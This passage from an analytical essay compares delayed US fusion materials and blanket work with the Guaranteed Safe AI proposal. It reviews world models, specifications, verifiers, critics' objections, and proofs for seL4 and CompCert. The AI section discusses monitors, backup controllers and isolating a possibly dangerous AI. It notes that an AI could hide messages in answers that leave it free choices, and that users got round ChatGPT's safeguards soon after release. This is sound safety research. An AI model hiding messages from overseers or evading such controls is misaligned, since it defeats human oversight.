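| Tritium breeding and fuel processing | 69 | 56 | 89 |
| Everything else | 189 | 236 | 273 |
| Total | 790 | 806 | 755 |
| Share for materials, breeding and fuel | 19% | 16% | 21% |

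The department published a roadmap in October 2025, the first month of fiscal 2026, and finalised it the following June, according to Orrick's *U.S. DOE Finalizes Roadmap to Accelerate Commercial Fusion* (2026). The roadmap aims to put fusion power on the grid by the mid-2030s and names six core challenges, only one of which is confinement. The others are structural materials, plasma-facing components, the fuel cycle, the blanket and the engineering of the whole plant. Funding for materials, breeding and fuel processing fell by 14 percent in fiscal 2026.

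The 2027 request would raise the share to 21 percent, mainly because it adds 33 million dollars for tritium breeding and fuel processing. But combined funding for materials, breeding and fuel processing would barely exceed its 2025 level. The table somewhat understates the effort, because "everything else" includes partnerships with private companies, some of which will build test stands for materials and fuel. Congress was still drafting the 2027 spending bill in late 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

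A small share does not by itself prove neglect, because a large tokamak costs far more to run than a metallurgy laboratory. The history of the neutron source is stronger evidence. In 2020 the community plan recommended starting its design and construction immediately, and the department's advisers ranked it as their highest-priority new facility. Seven budgets later, the department proposes to start evaluating whether it needs one, which is the first formal step towards a large project.

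### Why the work waited

Early on, there was little reason to study the walls of a reactor that might never work. By the early 1960s, plasmas were losing heat in so many unexpected ways that many physicists doubted magnetic fusion could ever produce net energy. Only the Soviet tokamak results of the late 1960s revived their hopes.

The difficulty of confinement had already led researchers to choose deuterium and tritium as fuel, because they fuse at a lower temperature than other candidates. In the early days of fusion, everything else seemed impossible, according to Wired's *Nuclear Fusion Is Already Facing a Fuel Crisis*. This fuel made confinement easier, but it also produces 14 MeV neutrons and requires reactors to breed tritium.

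Doubts about confinement cannot explain the later delays. American planners put neutron sources on their list in the 1970s, when plasmas were much further from breakeven, and cancelled FMIT in the 1980s, after plasmas had improved. Planners who were waiting for better confinement would have become more willing to build a neutron source as plasmas improved.

Professional habits may explain more of the delay. *Out of Gas*, Clery's 2022 article in Science, describes plasma physicists as single-minded about reaching breakeven and inclined to see matters such as tritium supply as "trivial" engineering. Their usual measure of progress, plasma gain, encouraged this. By that measure, JET's record shot was about a factor of three short of breakeven. John Holdren, a plasma physicist by training and President Obama's former science adviser, calculates in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype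 about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that the same shot was about a factor of 70 short of true electrical breakeven.

Holdren thinks the problems beyond breakeven are "not much easier than the breakeven problem itself" and that the first successful commercial reactor will come after 2050. He says he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017, so his judgement of the old problems is more reliable than his judgement of the new companies.

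Official planning also treated materials as a late concern, although the steel has to be ready before the plasma can run for long. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2009 Congressional Budget* said the emphasis would "necessarily expand" from the hot core of the plasma to its interaction with materials as the programme approached a burning plasma.

Stacey offered a more respectable version of the "mere engineering" view, arguing that disciplined engineers could make a fusion reactor reliable, as they had the modern jet airliner despite its complexity. He pointed to the design of ITER, which had taken about 1,500 person-years and 800 million dollars of supporting research by 1999. But aircraft engineers can run an engine on a test stand until it breaks and then build a better one, whereas nobody has ever had a test stand for a fusion blanket. Building one was among the things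 the programme kept postponing.

Cost is the best explanation for the missing neutron source. IFMIF-DONES should cost about 800 million euros to build and commission. Allowing for inflation, this is more than the American magnetic fusion budget for 1994, and about five years of that budget's spending on development and technology. A director who wanted such a machine in the 1990s would have had to close the tokamaks or persuade Congress to increase a budget it was cutting.

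But much of the postponed work did not need intense fusion neutrons. Kurtz and colleagues listed the data a first test reactor would require for doses up to 10 dpa, a range in which they did not consider radiation the main concern. The list includes joining and fabrication, fatigue under changing heat loads, corrosion by coolants, inspection and maintenance. They noted that engineers can collect these data faster than data on radiation damage. Yet the American programme concentrated on structural materials, partly because it lacked the money to study breeding and insulating materials as well.

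The physicists' attitude, as Clery describes it, explains the delay in this cheaper work better than cost does. But his evidence is mostly testimony, and engineers who felt ignored are not neutral witnesses. Congress also contributed to the delay by pushing the programme towards plasma science in 1995, which is hard to blame on the physicists' low opinion of engineering. *Fall 1999 Update* (1999), in Issues in Science and Technology, reported critics' complaint that fusion research still had no connection to the market it was meant to serve.

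### The case for doing things in order

Planners with too little money can defend putting plasma physics first. If confinement had failed, the money spent on blankets would have been wasted. Waiting also lets engineers test better materials. Kurtz and colleagues remarked in 2010 that none of the reduced-activation materials then in use had existed 15 years earlier. A neutron source that opened in 1985 would therefore have spent its first years testing alloys that have since been replaced.

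A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose planners in 1985 gave confinement an even chance of success within 20 years. Waiting to build the neutron source would have saved its cost if confinement failed, but if confinement succeeded, a working plant might have come ten years late for lack of data on the walls. At even odds, waiting is the better choice only if a ten-year delay costs less than the source.

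Putting off a neutron source that would cost a few hundred million dollars can be justified only if fusion power is worth little. Many people in the late 1980s may have thought so, because energy was cheap. Stacey expected electricity from fusion to cost about 50 percent more than from new fission plants. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for people who doubt that fusion is worth having, and those who ran the programme could not easily make it.

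The defence also depends on engineers catching up quickly once the plasma works. At IFMIF-DONES, the first samples irradiated to 20 dpa will come about 14 years after the official start of construction. Some of that time was spent waiting for money, so a fully funded project might take ten years. The latest sensible start is 14 years before the dates that American advisers and officials have set.

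| Target | Date | Latest start for a neutron source |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's research office, 1987: learn whether fusion can fulfil its promise | about 2017 | 2003 |
| Department's advisory committee, 2020: basis for a pilot plant | 2040s | 2026 or later |
| National Academies, 2021: operate a pilot plant | 2035–2040 | 2021–2026 |
| Department of Energy, 2025: power on the grid | mid-2030s | about 2021 |

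These starting dates are generous, because designers have to choose their steel years before a plant opens. Even so, by 2003 a new project could have made up any delay that the cancellation of FMIT in the 1980s caused to the 1987 timetable. No plant has had to wait for neutron data so far, because the plasma work also ran late. A defender of sequencing could fairly argue that an earlier neutron source would have spent 20 years producing data for reactors nobody was ready to build.

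That argument fails for the current American target. The mid-2030s date required a start in about 2021, so the 2020 call for immediate construction looks about right. A late neutron source would hurt the second generation of blankets more than the first, which could run on fission data. In Britain, UKAEA lists the long-lead materials for STEP, its prototype plant for the early 2040s, ahead of the opening of IFMIF-DONES. STEP's designers will therefore have to order some parts without fusion data, even though they have longer to prepare than the Americans.

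Putting off work on tritium supply has done little harm so far, because a buyer who wants a first load in 2055 has until the mid-2040s to order it.

The delay in blanket work is harder to excuse. MIT's first BABY experiment needed only a small crucible of salt and two commercial neutron generators, and a university could probably have done something similar decades earlier. Robotic pipe welding needs even less, because engineers can practise on clean steel. The Department of Energy now plans to start designing a combined test facility for blankets and the fuel cycle in 2027, 41 years after Abdou and colleagues published their calculation.

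## Guaranteed Safe AI and the world model it requires

Fusion engineers described the tritium problem decades before anyone paid to test a blanket, and researchers who hope to prove AI systems safe were also early in naming their own hard problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of their plan. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and its lead author was then at ARIA, a British government agency that was funding work on the idea. The paper's conclusion lists three difficult problems: building accurate world models that people can understand, writing precise specifications, and verifying large systems.

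Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI want proofs because tests miss failures. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. Tests also need more trials when failures are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million consecutive uses without a failure, under the same conditions the system will meet later. A proof could establish that bound without running the system.

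### A model, a specification and a verifier

In a Guaranteed Safe AI system, the AI proposes an action or a plan, and a verifier checks the proposal against a specification, using a world model to work out the consequences. Only proposals that pass take effect. The AI can remain a black box, which is a large part of the appeal because nobody can yet prove much about the inside of a big neural network.

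An appendix defines the parts mathematically. A policy is the AI's rule for choosing actions based on everything it has seen and done. A world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification gives each pair of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt this year. The verifier calculates or bounds the score, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a range people have agreed to accept.

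The model returns a set of distributions because some probabilities are unknown. A power company may know that a generator breaks down 3 percent of the time, but it cannot assign probabilities to how much electricity a new factory will use. It can still give a range, say 0 to 50 megawatts. The verifier then has to find the worst case in that range.

In the main text, Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. The formal definition leaves this condition out, so a system could meet the definition with a world model that is badly wrong. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification from validation. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished system meet people's actual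 needs, and a proof provides only verification.

### How the paper grades each part

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, with six levels for the world model.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can look inside |
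| 2 | A learned distribution over cause-and-effect models, tested against models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have checked in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the proof holds in every possible world |

Neither level 0 nor level 5 includes a world model. At level 0 nobody has written down the assumptions about the world, while level 5 covers guarantees that need no such assumptions. The sorting routine from the first section is at level 5, because its output is in order whatever happens outside the computer. Almost all claims about harm to people depend on assumptions about the world.

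Level 4 takes an enormous amount of computation, and even perfect physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone. Level 2 takes less effort because a machine does most of the work, but learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. The suggested remedy is to keep many theories and weight each by how well it fits the data. Doing this exactly takes far too much computation, so researchers have to approximate.

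Designers can mix levels within one system. They might require level 5 for the sensors but accept a much lower level for modelling how people behave.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise certain human concepts |
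| 5 | Formal rules that an AI has assembled from parts people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications, such as a requirement that a drone stay inside a safe region. At higher levels, the specification starts to depend on the world model. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what happens to the person who follows it, so a formal rule against harmful advice needs a detailed model of that person's circumstances.

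A second appendix gives a starting definition of harm. Every outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and every situation gets a default utility. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and a different action would have led to a better one. To apply this definition when a robot brings a patient's medicine two hours late, the world model has to work out how the patient's body would have responded if the medicine had arrived on time. The paper calls putting the definition into practice, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

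Designers often replace a vague term like harm with something they can measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may track harm well in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for it.

The verifier has eleven levels. Level 0 gives no numerical assurance. Levels 1 to 5 progress from improvised checks to a standard set of tests, randomised tests, and then automated searches for failures, which at level 5 also examine the system's internal states. At level 6 the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 7 also examines the internal states, and level 8 also calculates how much is still uncovered when the search stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that the system cannot fail. At level 10 the proof is also short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or higher.

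A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, because even a rigorous level 9 proof applies only to the model, and a level 1 model is a simulator that nobody understands.

### What the model must contain

In the paper's simplest example, an AI translates a program from C into Rust, a newer programming language. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of listed security flaws. The world model consists of limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do.

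A C function that adds two whole numbers and halves the result can fail when the numbers are large. On most machines, ordinary C integers go up to 2,147,483,647, and the language does not define what happens when a sum exceeds that. A proof that the function is correct therefore has to assume that the sum stays within the limit. If another program passes in 1.5 billion twice, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. But a programmer can write this assumption in one line, and the function can check it on every call and refuse bad inputs. It is harder to specify what an attacker can do, since hackers have broken into some verified systems through the physical hardware.

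The paper mentions power grids only as infrastructure worth protecting, without an example, but a simplified one with invented numbers shows how the model grows. European grids run at 50 hertz. When a power station fails, the frequency starts to fall, and the spinning generators that remain slow the fall:

rate of fall = 50 × power lost ÷ (2 × *H* × running capacity),

where *H* is how many seconds the generators could supply their full output from their rotation alone. Suppose 50 gigawatts of generators are running and one gigawatt fails. If *H* is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.125 hertz per second. An AI controls a large battery, and the specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.5 hertz. The battery has 4 seconds to replace the lost power.

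*H* changes during the day as operators switch power stations on and off, so the model might allow any value from 2 to 4 seconds. In the worst case, when *H* is 2 seconds, the frequency falls twice as fast as when it is 4, and the battery has only 2 seconds to respond. A proof that the battery always responds within that time covers every value in the range, so nobody has to measure the real one. This is called conservative over-approximation because the model includes everything that could really happen, plus some things that could not.

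Suppose the model leaves out rooftop solar panels, some of which disconnect themselves when the frequency falls too fast. If another gigawatt of solar power drops out just after the station, the battery has about one second. Homes may then lose power even though the proof is correct. Grid engineers know about solar panels and would probably include them. They would also need to model the limits of each power line, the automatic switches that protect equipment, the weather, and operators who sometimes act by hand.

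Acting among people is harder still. In the paper's example of a household robot, the specification includes cleaning, fetching things and keeping humans from harm. The world model lists home layouts, household tasks and limits on the robot's behaviour, but not people, so it cannot represent whether anyone gets hurt. The example is only a few lines long, though, and the one about self-driving cars does include models of humans and their preferences.

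Dalrymple and colleagues accept that many systems will need a model of human behaviour. They doubt that such a model could be both accurate and understandable, because it would amount to a general AI. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe whichever of those behaviours occur.

This works for collisions. Suppose a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs half a second to stop. In that time the person covers up to 1 metre and the robot a quarter of a metre, so a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres will stop before they touch. But the set of possible movements has to be wide enough, because a child running toward the robot at 3 metres per second would hit it while it was still moving.

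The method fails when the harm depends on what the person does next. Someone who asks a robot for a kitchen knife might cut vegetables or hurt themselves. If the model allows for both, no proof can show that handing over the knife is safe. If it allows only for cutting vegetables, the proof covers only people who do that. Medicine and advice raise the same difficulty. A model that allows for everything people might do rules out most useful help, and a narrower one needs a theory of what people are likely to do.

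### One in a million, given the model

Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, provided the world model is right, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the model omits something relevant. If it does, the proof gives no information about the probability of harm, so the only safe assumption is that harm is certain:

total risk ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

The assured bound is one in a hundred, ten thousand times weaker than the proof's own bound of one in a million. Tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would still leave the total at one in a hundred.

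The actual risk could be far lower, because many omissions are harmless. If only one omission in a thousand led to harm, the total risk would be about one in 90,000. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an expert's estimate, which the proof does not support. Without such an estimate, keeping the total risk near one in a million requires 99.9999 percent confidence in the model.

Breeding blankets have the same gap. The tritium shortfall in some mock-ups was about 40 times the uncertainty that ARC's designers gave for their simulated breeding ratio.

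Dalrymple and colleagues give their own version of the calculation in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, with a model that is wrong once in a million steps, that lower bound falls to about 92% after one day.

| Period | Steps | Assured probability of staying safe |
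|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| One day | 86,400 | 91.7% |
| One year | 31.5 million | practically zero |

Assuring 99 percent for a year would require an ε of about 3 in 10 billion. The formula also treats errors as isolated events, each with its own small probability. But the solar panels are missing from the model at every step, and their absence has no effect until a power station fails.

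### Exact models and sound ones

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission to software. For AI systems in the physical world, he expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

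He also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats or measure their starting conditions. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Nora Ammann, who also worked on the 2024 paper, answered these and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her main reply is that a model has to be accurate but not exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody knows the temperature. For machines whose important quantities have known limits, as *H* does on the grid, this largely resolves the objection about starting conditions. A robot that only has to avoid collisions doesn't need a map of anybody's brain, but a system that can hurt people through what they believe or decide might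 need something close to that.

Dickson also accuses the field of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can take weaker forms, such as a proof that a temperature has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 15 °C. The 2024 paper does allow for such bounds throughout. But Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both later worked on that paper, had made the stronger claim in 2023, when they called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AGI is an AI about as capable as people across the board).

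The two sides disagree most about biology. The 2024 paper includes an example in which an AI verifies that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes a coarser test that would check every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If none could get the virus into a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. She admits that the test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. The test does over-approximate risk, but only the risk of infection. A sequence that codes for a toxin could pass it, so the model behind the test would still have the kind of omission that dominates the total risk.

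In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes to avoid modelling the biology. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would make nothing else. A verifier can easily check whether a sequence is on the list. But the board would have to do the difficult modelling by hand, and researchers would have to wait for it to approve anything new. Omohundro adds that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that decides automatically which sequences are safe. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism still applies to the 2024 paper, whose example is close to such a system.

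Dickson raises another problem that a better world model would not solve. The owner of a DNA machine with a safety proof cannot easily check that the proof describes that particular machine. Tegmark and Omohundro want to build up from simple verified chips and sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them. That would protect a finished machine, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had built what the proof describes.

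### Sets of models, monitors and backup controllers

Another way to guard against a wrong model is to use many. If a proof holds for every model in a set, only one of them has to be right. The risk is then that all of them are wrong, which should be less likely than the one in a hundred for a single model. It may not be much less likely, because models built by the same people from the same data tend to have the same omissions.

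Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, suggests how a system could learn such models as it works. He says that current methods for verifying an AI during training either assume an accurate model of the relevant dangers, need complete knowledge of how the environment behaves, or fail to scale. He writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings.

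Delgrange's example is a warehouse delivery robot that finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe because it has never seen the forklifts there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. This deals with omissions better than adding more models does, because the system stops relying on predictions about places it hardly knows. It helps less when something new happens in a familiar place. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange concedes that the existing method closest to his idea, which accepts a change only if it is an improvement under every plausible model, needs a lot of data and does not scale.

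Most engineers would also add a run-time monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicted. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that, a couple of steps ahead, the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than that the AI's plan is safe over a long period. This is a good answer to the complaint that safety is too hard to specify, provided such a backup exists.

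On a power grid, a monitor would notice the frequency falling faster than the model allows, and automatic switches could cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. A self-driving car is harder because nobody can just turn off its controller at speed, but the car can usually slow down and pull over. A backup controller can't help a patient who has already swallowed the wrong pill.

If the monitor catches 99 percent of harmful omissions in time, the assured bound improves from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. But the 99 percent figure has to come from tests or experience, so the new bound depends more on testing than on the proof.

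A monitor also makes short guarantees worthwhile. Dickson considers short guarantees a weakness, and Ammann replies that designers can verify a system for a limited time and shut it down unless it passes again. The footnote's formula gives a 99.6 percent guarantee for each hour, but 24 of these in a row still give 91.7 percent for the day. Repeating the check helps only if the operators learn something in between, such as that the model has started to go wrong.

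Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's post, calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is too harsh as engineering criticism. The guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, so it makes sense to watch for signs that the model is failing. He has a better case against the name, since few people who hear "guaranteed safe" would expect the guarantee to depend on a condition with a one in a hundred chance of being false.

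Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. That holds for guarantees, but trials can still provide weaker evidence that doesn't depend on a complete model. A trial on a real grid includes the solar panels even if nobody thought to model them. Because trials tend to miss rare events and proofs miss whatever the modeller left out, there are good reasons to use both.

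"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would have to predict the world well. That may be true, but a model inside a neural network reaches at most level 1 on the paper's scale for world models.

### Narrow tasks and broad claims

Ammann's reply on scope concedes the most. She says the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. Most of Dickson's objections are much weaker within those limits, because grid engineers already have good models and know roughly where those models fail.

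Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a smaller success in a narrow task. His group took a neural network that had learned to add numbers, extracted its method as ordinary code, and proved the code correct for all numbers, not just those in the training data. Addition has an exact specification and needs no model of the outside world, so the result is evidence only about verification. Tegmark also thinks that advanced AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as untested drugs are. This comparison gives only limited support to proofs, because drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials.

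Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe the approach as suited to well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it can work, but as necessary for current or near-future AI when arguing that it matters. He acknowledges that different people often make the two arguments. He also calls the proposal "vaporware", though another commenter thought it unfair to use that label less than a year after the paper appeared.

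The complaint about scope is somewhat justified for Ammann's post. She wants to use the method on AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The best available answer is that nobody would need one, because people would never converse with the AI and would receive only solutions that had passed the verifier.

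To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann wants a proof that each solution is correct and is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. But many practical problems have more than one good answer. A power schedule with 24 hourly settings and 100 acceptable values for each leaves the AI about 160 bits of free choice, enough to encode 20 characters of text. She suggests capping this freedom when a unique answer can't be achieved.

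With these restrictions, the strongest case for Guaranteed Safe AI is a system that schedules a power grid and does not talk to people. Such a system would be worth having, but Hatfield-Dodds argues that verified tools cannot compete with generally capable AI, and companies can already sell AI systems that talk to people.

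## Verified software that failed outside its proof

Guaranteed Safe AI is still a proposal, so its proofs have no track record, but proofs about ordinary software do. Since the 2000s, researchers have published correctness proofs for an operating-system kernel, a compiler, several distributed databases and the Wi-Fi security protocol, and attackers and testers have then looked for failures. People wrote each specification and each model of the software's environment by hand, and those models were tiny compared with the world model that an AI system would need.

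### An operating-system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the processor's low-level language. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

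They described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, the executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the kernel itself. They proved that the executable specification allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the executable one can do. For example, the abstract specification lets the kernel run any ready program. The C code chooses among them by priority, which the abstract specification allows.

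In the model, user programs may change their own memory in any way, so the proof also covers malicious programs. The proof therefore implies that the kernel never crashes, never enters an infinite loop, and rejects every malformed request.

These guarantees rest on assumptions. On a 2009 slide, Klein and colleagues summed up the result as "0 bugs", with the footnote "conditions apply". They assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the processor's cache management and the hardware were correct, and checked the cache handling with ordinary tests. *HYDRA* (2017), a security design built on seL4, also assumes that no device bypasses the kernel to write to memory and that no program learns secrets by timing the hardware. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), complex jobs such as memory management also run outside the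 kernel, where the proof does not apply.

The project's records show where the effort went.

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Prototype, including the design | 2 |
| Executable specification, translated from the prototype | 0.25 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof linking the two specifications | 8 |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | under 3 |

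The abstract specification took about 3 percent as long as the proofs specific to seL4, which suggests that writing the specification isn't always the hard part. But a kernel has a small, precise interface, and the team built on a long line of similar kernels.

The first stage of the proof also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier.

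The proof also found far more coding errors than use did. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof began in earnest, and the proof exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. A determined testing campaign would probably have found more than 16, so the comparison slightly overstates the proof's advantage.

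Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would take about 8 person-years to build with its proof, twice their estimate for the same kernel without one. One new feature changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

The developers then reduced what their proof had to assume. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a proof that the kernel's binary code, the instructions the processor runs, matches the C code. This removed the compiler from the trusted base, which is everything a proof takes for granted. The developers also proved that the kernel enforces its access rules. They now accurately call seL4 "bug free" with respect to its specification.

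### Attackers in a helicopter

The best-known trial of seL4 was part of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, started in 2012. One test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At the start of the programme, professional attackers easily took over its computer.

Engineers then used seL4 to divide the helicopter's mission computer into separate compartments. They rewrote other critical parts in programming languages that rule out common errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Ruling out these errors is a much weaker guarantee than a full proof of correctness.

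In 2015 the organisers gave the attackers control of the compartment that ran the camera and about six weeks to reach the rest of the system. The attackers failed to break out of the compartment or disrupt the flight.

Unlike a proof, this trial included everything the engineers had left out of their models. The attackers were free to attack the start-up code, the configuration or the hardware, but found no way through any of them. However, the trial used only one team with limited time, and the proof behind the compartments did not cover threats such as jamming the helicopter's radio.

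### Leaks through time

The timing assumption has been much harder to remove than the assumption about the compiler. Two programs on one processor share its caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. If one program's reads take longer, it can infer that the other program has pushed its data out of the cache, and from many such delays it can sometimes work out the other program's secrets. The 2009 model contains no clock, so nobody could state in it that such leaks don't happen.

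The developers later proved that seL4 stops information from flowing between compartments through memory, but that proof also left out timing. In 2019 Qian Ge, Gernot Heiser and colleagues added "time protection" to seL4. The kernel gives each compartment its own part of the shared cache and, before switching compartments, clears the hardware state it cannot divide. This closed most of the leaks they measured, but some processors held hidden state that the kernel could not reliably clear.

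Part of the remaining difficulty is that chip makers' manuals define what each instruction computes but usually not how long it takes or what traces it leaves. Heiser's group has called for a new contract between hardware and operating systems that covers timing. Until chip makers agree to one, anyone trying to prove the absence of timing leaks has to guess at part of the hardware model.

### A compiler under random testing

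A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a C compiler developed by researchers in France, comes with a machine-checked proof that if it finishes compiling a program, and the program avoids operations that the C standard leaves undefined, the output behaves as the source code requires.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs with exactly one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the rest probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

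CompCert's errors were outside its proof. Six bugs were in the then-unverified front end, which reads the source code. In one, a program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a true-or-false expression, whose value is 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but CompCert mishandled the signed comparison, so the test evaluated to false in the compiled code.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can go no lower than −32,768, but the model left out this limit. CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432. Nothing dangerous happened, but only because the assembler, an unproved program that turns the instructions into binary code, rejected it.

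The team used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no wrong translations in its middle end, the part that optimises code. All the other compilers had such bugs. This is strong evidence for the proof, but only for the features Csmith covered, which excluded decimal arithmetic, recursion and dynamic memory. In response to the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

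Random testing has remained useful. In a reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be a CompCert developer wrote that Csmith helps check the formal description of C. When the developers added 64-bit integers, Csmith also found missing cases that made the compiler stop.

Later errors followed much the same pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, audited everything the proof assumes. The wrong translations they describe came from unverified code or mistaken models. In one case, the code that copies blocks of memory produced wrong programs on four processor families, with no error message.

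They also found more worrying errors, affecting three processor families, in the lists of registers that certain instructions overwrite. (Registers are the processor's few fastest storage slots.) These errors don't appear to have caused any wrong translations, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the affected registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that kept lasting data there, proved it correct, and still released a compiler that produced wrong code.

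Bugs in the proof checker are a smaller worry. Coq, which checks CompCert's proof, has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that anyone would accidentally exploit one in a way that both inspection and testing would miss.

Combining two proofs is harder. The proofs of seL4 and CompCert use different logics and may rely on different interpretations of C. Heiser therefore argued against compiling seL4 with CompCert and preferred to check the output of GCC, an ordinary compiler, directly against the description of C used in seL4's proof.

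CompCert is now part of the safety case for nuclear reactors. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the reactor company Framatome uses it for software that can shut down a plant. Engineers draw diagrams, a generator turns them into C, and CompCert compiles the C. A checker that shares no code with the generator compares the C with the diagrams.

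The generated programs copy memory constantly, so they depend on the same unproved part of CompCert that had failed on four processor families. Berard and Kreckel wanted to make the copying faster, and replaced its unverified expansion into instructions with a proved one. This sped up the programs and also reduced the amount of code that must be trusted without proof.

### Three distributed systems

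Distributed systems spread data over several computers so that the service survives when one fails. Their protocols are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems, the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

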